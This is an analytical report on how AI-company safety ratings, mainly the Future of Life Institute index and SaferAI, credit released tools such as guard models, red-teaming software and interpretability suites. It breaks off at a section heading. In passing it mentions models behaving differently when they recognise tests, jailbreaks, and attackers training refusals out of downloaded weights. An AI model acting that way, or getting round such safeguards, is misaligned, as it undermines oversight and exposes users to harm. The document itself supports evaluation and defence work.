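# How external ratings of AI companies credit released safety tools

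## Released safety tools and how companies are rated

A released safety tool is software, model weights or data meant to make AI systems safer, which a company lets outsiders download and use. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, Alibaba and Mistral have all released such tools. Outside organizations publish ratings that grade or score several AI companies on safety. Some of these organizations write a rule for whether releasing a safety tool should raise a company's score. When they don't address the question, the answer depends on how they happened to define their categories.

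The decision matters because ratings are meant to change what companies do. The Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". At the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored companies' written safety policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects hiring or dealings with regulators. If that is right, companies will probably do more of whatever raises their scores.

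### The kinds of tool

**Guard models.** A guard model reads the inputs or outputs of another AI system and flags or blocks harmful ones. The French company Mistral released one called Shieldstral in August 2026. It has 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), few enough to run on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The user is typically a developer who runs a chatbot or an online forum. For each item, the developer supplies an instruction about how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the text or image to judge. According to *Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report, the model computes a raw score *y* for the answer "yes" and *n* for "no", and turns them into a single safety score:

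s = exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n))

Equal raw scores for "yes" and "no" give 0.5, and a "yes" score one unit higher than the "no" score gives about 0.73. Anything above 0.5 counts as a yes, and the developer decides whether to block the item, send it to a human or do nothing. Because the policy is part of the question, a cybersecurity research tool and a mental-health platform can use the same model and get different answers about the same text.

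**Red-teaming and evaluation software.** Red teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails, and evaluation means systematically measuring how a model behaves. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri does both. A researcher picks a behaviour to look for, such as deception, and an automated agent holds long conversations with the model under test, using simulated users and tools. Petri then scores and summarises the results. Anthropic says testing a hypothesis this way takes minutes of hands-on work.

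A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so Petri 3.0 has an add-on that can run tests with a real product's instructions and surrounding software. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, in May 2026, and that Anthropic has used the tool on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Microsoft's PyRIT is a comparable tool that security teams can use to test a finished application through a web connection or an automated browser.

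**Interpretability tools** let researchers study a model's internal computation as well as the text it produces. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers the company's open-weight Gemma 3 models. Google publishes these models' parameters, so anyone can run and alter them. The suite consists largely of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and ideally each matches something a person can recognise. A researcher runs a prompt through Gemma 3, sees which features become active, and tries to trace an odd answer back to them. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* points newcomers to a browser demo and a tutorial notebook.

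A **watermark detector** checks text, images or sound for a watermark, a hidden pattern left by the generator that made them. Google made its SynthID Text system open source in October 2024. It uses secret keys to nudge a model's choice among likely next words. A developer who has watermarked a chatbot's output can later run a passage through the detector with the same keys to estimate whether the chatbot wrote it. The detector can't identify text from a model whose operator never added the watermark.

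### How a rating works

Raters rely mostly on public evidence: research papers, company policies, the reports that accompany new models, and news coverage. The Future of Life Institute collected such material up to 3 June 2026 for the latest edition of its ratings and added a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Companies control most of what they disclose, and the institute concedes it has to assume their official reports are truthful. Released tools are unusual evidence because a rater can download one and test whether it works.

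The rater then sorts the evidence into indicators. An indicator is a single question or item of evidence that the rater uses to assess a company, such as whether outside experts tested its model before release. The rater groups related indicators into domains and grades each domain. Each indicator and domain has a weight, which is the share of the final score it determines, and the rater adds up the weighted results.

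A hypothetical rating scores two companies, Alder and Birch, on testing (60% of the final score) and research (40%). Published work on alignment (making AI systems pursue intended goals and stay under human control) counts for three quarters of the research score, and released tools count for the rest. Alder does serious research and has released no tools, while Birch does little research but has released an excellent tool.

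| Indicator | Weight in final score | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 60% | 70 | 50 |
| Published alignment research | 30% | 80 | 20 |
| Released safety tools | 10% | 0 | 100 |
| **Final score** | | **66** | **46** |

Alder leads by 20 points, but the rater could alter that lead by changing the weights, even if neither company did anything different. If the rater drops the tools indicator and gives its weight to published research, Alder scores 74 and Birch 38, a lead of 36. If the rater instead moves weight from research to tools, the two companies tie when tools make up 22.5% of the final score, and Birch leads above that.

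Real ratings are often less explicit than this. Stelling and colleagues attach a weight to each of their 65 criteria, but the Future of Life Institute asks expert reviewers for one letter grade per domain and lets each reviewer decide how much any indicator should count, so readers can't look up how much a tool counted toward a grade. An indicator's weight can also depend on how indicators are grouped. If all domains count equally, and so do the indicators within each domain, an indicator in a domain of four has two and a half times the weight of one in a domain of ten.

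### What credit for a release could stand for

A rater could give points for a released tool to reward the company's **effort**. The release would then be a sign of how much staff time, money and computing power the company spends on safety, and the rater would want to know how much of each went into the tool.

Ratings could also reward **risk reduced outside the company**, that is, harm that other people's systems would have caused without the tool. Regardless of cost, this credit would depend on who uses the tool, how well it works for them, and its counterfactual effect, meaning the difference the release makes compared with what those users would have done without it.

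A rater could instead give the points for **openness**, the degree to which a company lets outsiders see, use and check its work. The rater would look at the licence, whether the weights are available and how good the documentation is, so a tool could earn full marks even if nobody downloaded it.

Gemma Scope 2 shows how much these can differ. Producing it took enormous effort. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. The release is also very open. It covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and the company believes it is the largest open-source release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

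A rater could give Gemma Scope 2 top marks for effort and openness, but would find it much harder to judge how much risk the suite has reduced. Google DeepMind hopes that researchers will use it to debug unexpected behaviour, which depends on other people's future work. The tools fit Gemma 3 and cannot simply be attached to another company's model. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also says that the team behind the suite has "deprioritized fundamental research" on tools like sparse autoencoders. This hardly proves the tools useless, since a team can lose interest in studying a technique and still find it useful.

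A less expensive release can also be the more useful one. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) released a set of written safety policies, formatted as prompts for the company's guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard. Writing the prompts presumably cost a tiny fraction of what Gemma Scope 2 did, but they might do more good for a small developer with teenage users and no safety staff.

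### The dispute over credit

Supporters of giving companies credit for released safety tools see the tools as a public good. In economics, that means something one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its maker cannot easily stop people from using. A company that gives a tool away pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so companies left to themselves will make too few. A better score in a prominent rating is one way to compensate them.

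The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, argued for open tools at a session it held with Mozilla, the UK AI Security Institute, Mistral and others in New Delhi in February 2026. It compared such tools to open-source antivirus software, which gave non-experts the confidence to use early personal computers for work and money. Many tools for checking AI systems, by contrast, are proprietary or demand a lot of expertise. ROOST, which promotes open-source tools for online safety, argues similarly in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that collaborating on these tools benefits both the companies that build products and the society that relies on those products.

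The guard model that ROOST helped OpenAI prepare is a good example for this side. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it as an open version of an internal system called Safety Reasoner, which uses reasoning to judge content against a written policy. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of all computing power. Few small firms could develop such a system from scratch, and the licence lets them use and modify this one freely. They still have to pay for the computing, and OpenAI admits the model can need a lot of it. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can also perform better.

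Sceptics reply that tools are cheap to release, and they can point to guard models as evidence. Mistral built Shieldstral on a small model it already had, and 45.2 million of the roughly 54.1 million training samples came from open-source text datasets. Alibaba's model team, Qwen (2025), had released its own guard model the previous September. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard model with only 0.8 billion parameters. On seven benchmarks of harmful prompts, it reached an average F1 score of 90.9, the best of the open guard models its developers compared. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) When a model that small can outscore other open guard models, a company that releases another one may be giving users little they could not already get.

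The sceptics' more serious worry is that released tools will substitute for work on the safety of a company's own models. A guard model filters another system's inputs and outputs. Releasing one doesn't show whether the company's most capable model pursues the goals its makers intended, or whether the company would hold that model back if it proved dangerous. Mistral came last in the July 2026 index, scoring 0.33 on a scale that runs to 4.3. The Future of Life Institute advised it to publish a safety framework (a policy on how a company identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its models), engage seriously with existential risk, and improve its weak results on safety benchmarks. Shieldstral, released four weeks after that result was reported in the news, does not address the first two recommendations. It might help customers who put it in front of a Mistral model, but it doesn't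 make the model itself safer.

Mistral objected to the verdict in a statement printed in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It said that the index penalises open-source efforts such as its own, because customers who download a model can add whatever safety controls they need. This argument is more about open models than safety tools, but a guard model is the kind of control such a customer would need.

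Both sides overstate parts of their case. A cheap tool can still be valuable, as the antivirus comparison suggests, and Gemma Scope 2 was expensive. The timing of Shieldstral does not show that Mistral neglected other safety work to build it. On the other side, calling a tool a public good does not show that anyone needed another one. Mistral and OpenAI stand to gain from credit for tools, and they work with the organisations that promote open ones. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns, which would incline them to look first at how companies control their most powerful models.

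Much of the disagreement is about whether a rating should measure a company's overall contribution to safety or only how well it manages the dangers of its own models. It would be strange to leave released tools out of the broader measure. Under the narrower one, a released tool is relevant only if the company also relies on it internally, as Anthropic does with Petri.

Three ratings have had to decide, openly or by default, how to treat released safety tools. They are the Future of Life Institute's index, SaferAI's ratings, and AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, whose list of companies' safety research the index incorporates. The dates for SaferAI and AI Lab Watch are those the Future of Life Institute gave in July 2026.

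| Rating | Issuer | What it grades | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine AI companies | July 2026 |
| SaferAI ratings | SaferAI | Companies' published safety frameworks | July 2026 |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | What AI companies do to avert catastrophic risks | September 2025 |

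## How the Future of Life Institute's index counts tool releases

None of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is about released safety tools. A release can still affect a company's grade, because reviewers may treat it as evidence for an indicator on another topic, such as safety research or watermarking. It can also lower the grade, because many safety tools consist of model weights, and the institute regards published weights as a hazard under one indicator, though as a service to researchers under another.

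### How evidence becomes a grade

The institute's staff compile the evidence into six grading sheets, one per domain. Each sheet defines the domain's indicators, explains why they matter, and describes what every company has done under each. Seven outside reviewers received the sheets on 3 June 2026. Six are academics and one founded the youth advocacy group Encode. They graded the domains closest to their expertise, giving each company a single letter grade for the whole domain, from A (4.0) to F (0). The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score.

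Each reviewer decides how much an indicator counts, so one who admires Gemma Scope 2 could give Google DeepMind a slightly better letter grade for it while another ignores it. The institute keeps individual grades confidential.

The index's numerical scores are safer than its letter grades for comparing companies. OpenAI's overall grade is a C+ in the text but a C in the table. Its score was 2.28, and a C+ is worth 2.3. Mistral's five Fs and one D- would average about 0.12 if every F were a zero, but its overall score is 0.33, so an F evidently covers a range of low averages.

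The index graded six companies in its first edition, in December 2024, and seven in summer 2025 (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*). The winter edition that followed graded eight, and Mistral became the ninth in 2026. For the 2026 edition, the institute kept 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two to the Current Harms domain, on safety incidents and military use. If all the indicators in a domain count equally, the additions cut each older Current Harms indicator's share of the total score from 1/42 to 1/54. Two of those older indicators, on fine-tuning and watermarking, can involve released tools.

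### Tools as safety research

A company's best chance of credit for a tool is in the Existential Safety domain, which covers preparation for extreme risks from AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. For Technical AI Safety Research, one of the domain's four indicators, the institute compiles publications that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI, extending a list from AI Lab Watch to the end of May 2026. The institute counts "weights, tools, code, transcripts, data" as well as papers, but notes that companies almost always publish these as part of a paper.

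A paper released with a usable tool presumably counts as one entry, the same as a paper without one. If so, the count gives a company no reason to do the extra work of turning a research result into software other people can run, such as writing documentation and fixing bugs. It's also unclear whether a major new version of an existing tool would add to the count. Critics object more broadly that counting papers ignores their quality and sometimes misses valuable work in other forms, a point *IAPS mapping technical safety research at AI companies* makes briefly.

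Whether a tool counts also depends on its subject. Gemma Scope 2 fits easily, because interpretability is the first example of relevant research in the institute's definition. Petri fits as well, since the definition covers evaluations of alignment. Guard models are harder to classify, and the definition neither names them nor rules them out. Stopping a chatbot from explaining how to culture a dangerous virus might help avert a large-scale misuse risk. Keeping insults off a forum would not, but the same guard model can often do both. The institute's table gives totals per year, with the titles in a linked spreadsheet, so the totals alone don't show whether Alibaba's two entries for 2025 include the guard model that its Qwen team released that September.

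The table below shows the research counts and overall scores. It also shows which companies publish the weights of their frontier (most capable) models, which will matter for Mistral's complaint about the index.

| Company | Overall score | Research entries, January 2023 to May 2026 | Publishes frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | No |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 28 | No |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 40 | No |
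| Meta | 1.32 | 9 | No |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 4 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0 | Yes |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0 | Yes |

Mistral's count of zero doesn't include Shieldstral, which came out about two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence. Shieldstral has a technical report, so it could count in the next edition if the institute considers it relevant to extreme risks.

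Reviewers clearly didn't convert these counts into grades. OpenAI has 12 fewer entries than Google DeepMind but got a higher grade for Existential Safety, a D+ rather than a D. Meta, with nine entries, and Alibaba, with four, both got an F. One likely reason is that the grading scale defines each letter by the quality of a company's strategy for keeping advanced AI under control. An A requires a comprehensive strategy with measurable safeguards, and an F means that no credible strategy exists. Because a good tool doesn't amount to a strategy, a reviewer who applied the scale literally would give little credit for it.

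Some reviewers also doubt the methods behind the tools. One argued against relying on interpretability as a main safety strategy, saying that "detection is not prevention" and that studying a model's internals leaves out the setting in which people use it. The institute advised Anthropic to treat prevention as seriously as interpretability and detection. A reviewer who shares these doubts might consider Gemma Scope 2 excellent research and still not raise Google DeepMind's grade much.

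The index mentions one guard system, Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, among the industry's "constructive attempts" at existential safety, though the panel judged those attempts "entirely inadequate". The classifiers screen what goes into and comes out of Anthropic's own models, so the mention doesn't suggest that a company would earn the same notice by giving a filter to other developers.

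### Tools as help for outside researchers

The indicator next to it, Supporting External Safety Research, doesn't list tools as evidence, though they seem to fit its stated purpose of encouraging companies to help researchers who lack the access or money to do their best work. The evidence it lists is mentoring, funding, and "deep model access", meaning access beyond what ordinary customers get, such as early use of an unreleased model or a version without safety filters.

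The company entries follow the list closely. Anthropic's covers its fellowship programme, its mentors at the MATS training programme for alignment researchers, and free model use, usually worth $1,000 per researcher. OpenAI's includes $7.5 million for a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind's includes a research fund that distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year. Anthropic's entry omits Petri and Google DeepMind's omits Gemma Scope 2, although outside researchers would struggle to build either tool themselves. The list describes only what evidence "may include", so a reviewer who already knew about these tools could take them into account, but one who relied on the sheet would not see them in these entries.

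The index does mention open model weights. It describes the weights that Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba publish as "de facto deep access", because a researcher with the weights can inspect and alter the model without asking anyone. It describes DeepSeek similarly, and highlights the intermediate versions the company saved during training, which let researchers study how a model develops.

The institute doesn't apply this consistently. Alibaba gets credit for the open weights of its smaller Qwen models, though it keeps its frontier weights private. Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models, and OpenAI has an open-weight family called gpt-oss. Neither company's entry under this indicator mentions these models, though the institute lists them elsewhere. Google's entry also leaves out Gemma Scope 2, a tool that helps people study the internals of Gemma 3. These omissions are especially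 hard to justify because the open model and the tool together come close to what the institute means by deep access.

### Open weights as a hazard

Published weights count against a company under Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning, in the Current Harms domain. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further to change its behaviour. A company can keep its main safety filters running when customers fine-tune a model on its servers. But customers who download the weights can train the refusals out of the model, and the company can't stop them unless it has built in some protection against tampering. The institute records that Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai release the full weights of their frontier models without such protection.

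The entry for OpenAI notes that the company protects its frontier weights, then lists its open models, including the guard model gpt-oss-safeguard, which it describes as supporting custom safety policies. The description is neutral or mildly favourable, and nothing suggests that OpenAI lost marks for the release. But the indicator exists because people can misuse downloaded weights, so a safety tool is out of place there. Someone who trains the safeguards out of a chatbot may get help with a crime, whereas doing the same to a guard model mostly produces a filter that no longer works. Treating the two alike could discourage companies from publishing guard models, which the institute could avoid by stating that the indicator covers only general-purpose models.

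Publishing weights hurts a company under fine-tuning but helps it on another indicator in the same domain, User Privacy. User Privacy covers whether a company trains on customers' data by default and whether customers can run its frontier model on their own machines. A hospital that runs the model itself needn't send patient records to an AI company.

### Watermark detectors

Watermarking is the only indicator whose definition explicitly includes public access to a safety tool. The institute looks at whether companies mark AI-generated text and images, how reliable detection is, and whether the public can use the detection tools. Google DeepMind does well, and the index lists "strong watermark protection" among the company's achievements.

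That praise seems to be more for watermarking Google's own output than for sharing the means to detect it. According to the grading sheet, Google's online detector is open only to approved journalists, media professionals and researchers, who must join a waiting list. The entry omits the open-source SynthID Text, which seems to be the sort of release that should earn credit under the definition. The three Chinese companies get a "yes" for watermarking because a national standard requires them to label AI-generated content, whether or not they have released a detector. A company could therefore do reasonably well on this indicator by obeying the law at home, and one that published an excellent detector for everyone might score no higher.

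Releasing a tool can count for a company, against it or not at all, depending on the tool. A guard model published with a paper might add one entry to the research list, appear under fine-tuning as another set of open weights, and go unmentioned under support for outside researchers. The institute chooses companies mainly for the capability of their models, and Microsoft isn't one of the nine, so it can't gain or lose anything for PyRIT.

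### The most a release could add

The institute averages the grades for the six domains, so each domain counts equally. Reviewers grade each domain as a whole, so any estimate of a tool's value depends on an assumption about how much each indicator within a domain counts. The table uses the simplest assumption, that they count equally, and shows how much raising one indicator from F to A would add to the overall score.

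| Domain | Indicators | Share of overall score per indicator | Gain from F to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Safety | 4 | 1/24 | 0.17 |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 1/24 | 0.17 |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | 1/24 | 0.17 |
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 1/36 | 0.11 |
| Current Harms | 9 | 1/54 | 0.07 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | 1/60 | 0.07 |

Technical AI Safety Research is one of four indicators in one of six domains, so it makes up 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24, or about 4%, of the overall score. An A is worth 4.0 points more than an F, so raising this indicator from an F to an A would add about 0.17 points (4.0 × 1/24) to the overall score.

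If a tool were good enough for reviewers to raise Mistral from F to A on this indicator, Mistral's score would rise from 0.33 to 0.50, passing DeepSeek at 0.47 but not xAI at 0.65. The same gain would take DeepSeek to 0.64, just below xAI, and Meta from 1.32 to 1.49, still about half a point behind Google DeepMind. A small change could reorder only Z.ai and Alibaba, whose scores differ by 0.01. Raising Alibaba one step on one Existential Safety indicator, such as from D to D+, would add 0.0125 and probably put it ahead.

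Even 0.17 is generous for a single release, because the indicator covers everything a company has published on the subject. Meta had nine entries and still received an F for the domain. If a tool raised Mistral from F to D on the research indicator, which would be a generous grade for one publication, Mistral's score would rise by 0.04 and it would remain last.

The research indicator could also count for more than the equal-weights assumption implies. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest in Existential Safety only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers. These two indicators evidently influenced the reviewers more than strategy or internal monitoring did, at least in separating the companies. At the extreme, if a panel based the whole domain grade on research, the indicator would be worth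 a sixth of the overall score, and a rise from F to A would add 0.67.

No company has come near that. Anthropic, which has the longest list of research, got a D+ for the domain. A D+ is worth 1.3 points, which adds about 0.22 to the overall score after dividing by six. That covers 46 publications, a fellowship programme, mentoring, free model use and any credit the reviewers gave for strategy and monitoring, so a single tool is unlikely to have added more than a few hundredths of a point. A company that wanted to improve its position in the index would have little reason to start by releasing tools.

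### Mistral's complaint about open models

Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts. Besides citing the safety controls that customers can add, the company said it was dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone, and called open models under independent scrutiny "the check on that concentration of power".

The grading sheets support the claim of a penalty in a narrow sense, because the fine-tuning indicator counts open weights against a company. But changing Mistral's grade on that indicator from an F to an A would only raise its score from 0.33 to 0.40, and it would still rank last. DeepSeek and Z.ai also release their frontier weights, so the same change would raise their scores too and leave Mistral as far behind them as before.

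Openness also earns credit elsewhere. Private hosting is one of two questions under User Privacy, and deep model access is one of three kinds of support for outside researchers. If every part counts equally, open weights help a company on about 2.3% of the overall score and hurt it on about 1.9%, so the index is close to neutral on them. Reviewers were free to weigh the parts differently, though, and a panel worried about catastrophic misuse may well have given that risk more weight.

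Mistral has a better argument about benchmarks, which make up four of the nine Current Harms indicators. They test the model itself, but a business that builds on an open model may put a guard model in front of it. Mistral came last on all four among the eight companies with results (Meta had none). On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model appropriately refuses requests that break regulations or company policies, Mistral Large 3 scored 0.40 and the next-lowest companies scored 0.77. A good filter would probably have stopped many of the requests that Mistral's model accepted.

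Other open-weight companies do much better on the same test without this allowance. Z.ai had the highest AIR-Bench score, at 0.94, and DeepSeek got 0.78, slightly above Google DeepMind. An open model can therefore refuse harmful requests as reliably as a closed one, at least before anyone tampers with it, and Mistral's low score is mostly due to its model. A guard model trained to flag harmful content is also unlikely to help much on the benchmarks that measure whether a model lies under pressure or is overconfident in its answers.

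Most of Mistral's poor result comes from its F grades in Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, and Governance and Accountability, which together make up half the overall score. The institute found no tests for dangerous capabilities in Mistral's documentation for Mistral Large 3, no outside testing before release, no bug bounty, no safety framework of the company's own and no public whistleblowing policy. Publishing weights doesn't prevent a company from doing any of these. Anyone can test an open model once it is out, but the company can't recall the weights if someone finds a serious problem, so testing before release matters more for an open model than for one the company can switch off.

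The overall ranking doesn't show whether openness affects a company's score. The top four are all American companies that keep their frontier weights private, but in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, both cautioned against reading this as a mark against open models. Near the bottom, xAI, which is closed, scores about the same as DeepSeek, which is open, and Z.ai, also open, scores higher than xAI. Tegmark said the top three might do well because they are American, or because they are the richest companies and have worked on this the longest, and he declined to guess which. Nine companies are too few to separate those explanations from the effect of openness.

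Mistral is right that the index has no good way to credit safety measures that customers add. A rater would need to know how many customers add them and how well they work, and the companies that publish weights often don't know this either. Mistral has easier ways to gain marks, such as answering the institute's survey, which it did not do. Taking part is an indicator in the Information Sharing domain. With equal weights, a rise from F to A on that indicator would add 0.07 to Mistral's score, almost exactly what it would gain from the same rise on fine-tuning.

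## How ratings of safety frameworks treat released tools

SaferAI gives companies even less credit for released tools than the Future of Life Institute does. Its raters read only each company's safety framework, and none of their 65 criteria covers releasing tools to outsiders. A tool can raise a company's score if the framework explains how the company uses it on its own models, but letting others download the tool makes almost no difference.

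### How SaferAI scores a framework

At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve that did. Mistral made the promise but hadn't published a framework by March 2026, so it has no score that Shieldstral could improve. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither made the promise nor published a framework. The twelve include Microsoft, which the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade.

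SaferAI adapted its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four dimensions, each worth 25% of the total:

- Risk identification: how the company works out what its models could do, including dangers nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the company will accept, and which measurable warning signs would make it act.
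- Risk treatment: what safeguards the company uses, and how it checks that they keep working.
- Risk governance: who makes decisions about risk, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

For each criterion, a company gets 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% means it gives limited information, and 50% means it gives decent information with important gaps. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). SaferAI's raters see only what the company has written, so they are judging a text even when they give 100%. Their scale uses the word "implementation", however, and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described 100% as meaning that a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way.

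| Company | Total score | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 12% |

These scores come from the March 2026 version of the paper and predate the July 2026 edition that the Future of Life Institute lists. Anthropic's score is based on a version of its framework that the company replaced in February 2026. The median score is 18%, and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would get 51%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of third-placed G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates.

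### Where a tool could count

Most of the criteria that a tool could affect are in risk treatment. SaferAI splits that dimension equally between the safeguards themselves and the monitoring of risks and safeguards, then divides each half further. Multiplying the weights at each level gives a criterion's share of the total. Safeguards against misuse, for example, make up 35% of the first half, and 60% of that depends on how precisely the company defines them:

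25% × 50% × 35% × 60% ≈ 2.6% of the total score

The table applies the same calculation to the criteria that best fit different kinds of tool.

| Kind of tool | Closest criterion | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | Precise definition of safeguards against misuse | 2.6% |
| Red-teaming software | Tests as thorough as a real attacker's efforts | 1.5% |
| Interpretability tools | Credible plans for showing that a capable model is safe | 1.5% |
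| Evaluation materials | Outsiders can repeat the company's tests of its safeguards | 1.5% |

Together these criteria make up about 7% of the total, and a tool is only part of what each one covers.

SaferAI wants companies to set pairs of thresholds in advance, so that if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability, its safeguards must reach a certain level of effectiveness. One example in the paper is a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A company that only lists a guard model in its framework would not earn full marks, because it hasn't said when it would use the guard model or how well the guard model would have to work.

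SaferAI accepts interpretability as a possible way to show that a model won't cause harm even if it is capable of doing so. Google DeepMind scored 25% for its plans in this area because it wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" and gave few details. Gemma Scope 2, its set of interpretability tools, might strengthen its case if Google DeepMind stated in its framework which tests it would run with such tools and when a model would have to pass them.

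Evaluation materials come closest to earning credit for a release. SaferAI gave Anthropic 50%, the highest score on the relevant criterion, for committing to share such materials publicly, because outsiders could then repeat Anthropic's tests of its own safeguards. The score added 0.75 points to Anthropic's total. Test materials that helped only other developers presumably wouldn't qualify.

### NVIDIA's framework

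The chipmaker NVIDIA names many released tools in its safety framework. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) says the company is "committed to providing open-source tooling" to help others build and use AI models safely. SaferAI has no criterion for that commitment. The closest criterion, sharing information with governments and other companies, determines only 0.4% of the total score. NVIDIA scored 50% on it for its security bulletins and incident-reporting procedures.

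The most prominent tool is NeMo Guardrails, open-source software that developers place around a language model. It can check the user's input, the documents the model retrieves, the model's requests to other software, and its final answer. SaferAI found that NVIDIA described these safeguards "with reasonable precision" but gave the company 25%, because it hadn't tied them to particular thresholds and could have given more detail. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and G42 had the highest score on this criterion, 50%.

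Simkin and colleagues also try to estimate how much safeguards of this kind reduce risk. They score each hazard with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4 and each of the other factors from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers for hazards that are harder to detect or predict. The worst possible hazard therefore scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In the framework's example, a model that could spread disinformation starts at 49. After NVIDIA blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of requests and adds a hidden watermark, the score falls to 5.

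SaferAI objected that NVIDIA doesn't explain how it reached these numbers or why a remaining risk of 5 is acceptable. The objection is sound. No combination of the permitted values even gives 49 (the closest is 48), so the figures are probably only illustrative, and they aren't evidence that the safeguards work.

NVIDIA did worse with Garak, its open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models. Volunteers help keep Garak's collection of attack techniques up to date, and it can run far more tests than people could by hand. SaferAI quoted NVIDIA's description of Garak under the criterion on whether a company tests its models as thoroughly as a real attacker would, but gave NVIDIA 0%. The raters wanted to know which attackers NVIDIA had in mind, how much computing power it uses for testing, and whether it considers attackers who have the model's weights. Such attackers are a realistic threat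 because NVIDIA publishes open models, and scanning a model with known attack prompts reveals little about what someone could do by retraining it.

Even so, 0% looks slightly harsh. SaferAI reserves that score for subjects a framework doesn't mention, but it says NVIDIA provides "minimal justification", which sounds more like 10%. SaferAI's supporting quotations also leave out NVIDIA's statement that it uses Garak as a "highest-priority assessment of models before release". That statement matters because it connects a public tool to NVIDIA's own practice, but it doesn't show that the tests are thorough enough. A score of 10% would have added only 0.15 points to NVIDIA's total.

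The next table lists criteria for which SaferAI quoted passages about safety tools or safeguards. The last column shows NVIDIA's score on each criterion multiplied by that criterion's share of the total.

| Criterion | Passage quoted | NVIDIA's score | Points added to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise definition of safeguards against misuse | NeMo Guardrails and its components | 25% | 0.66 |
| Proof that those safeguards are sufficient | Several layers of safeguards | 10% | 0.18 |
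| Checks that safeguards keep working | Red-team attacks on each guardrail | 25% | 0.50 |
| Tests as thorough as a real attacker's efforts | Garak | 0% | 0 |
| Evidence that a capable model is safe | WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge | 10% | 0.15 |

If SaferAI had given all these points for the tools alone, the tools would account for about 1.5 of NVIDIA's 16 points. NVIDIA could gain more by writing a better framework than by releasing another tool. If it earned a perfect score on the first criterion by stating precisely which guardrails it would use at every threshold, it would gain about 2 points and draw level with Microsoft and Amazon.

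Who made a tool also doesn't affect the rating. Outside researchers created the WMDP test, and NVIDIA got partial credit for mentioning that developers could use it to check whether they had removed hazardous knowledge from a model. NeMo Guardrails can run Llama Guard, a guard model that Meta released, and SaferAI quoted this as part of the evidence on NVIDIA's safeguards. For the same criterion, SaferAI quoted passages from Meta's framework that mention fine-tuning and misuse filtering but not Llama Guard. Both companies scored 25%.

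Meta's release of Llama Guard therefore counts as evidence for a company that uses it, but not for Meta. This is consistent with SaferAI's method, since NVIDIA described Llama Guard as one of its safeguards. Naming the model probably wouldn't have raised Meta's score anyway, because Meta hadn't tied its safeguards to thresholds either.

### Broader rubrics

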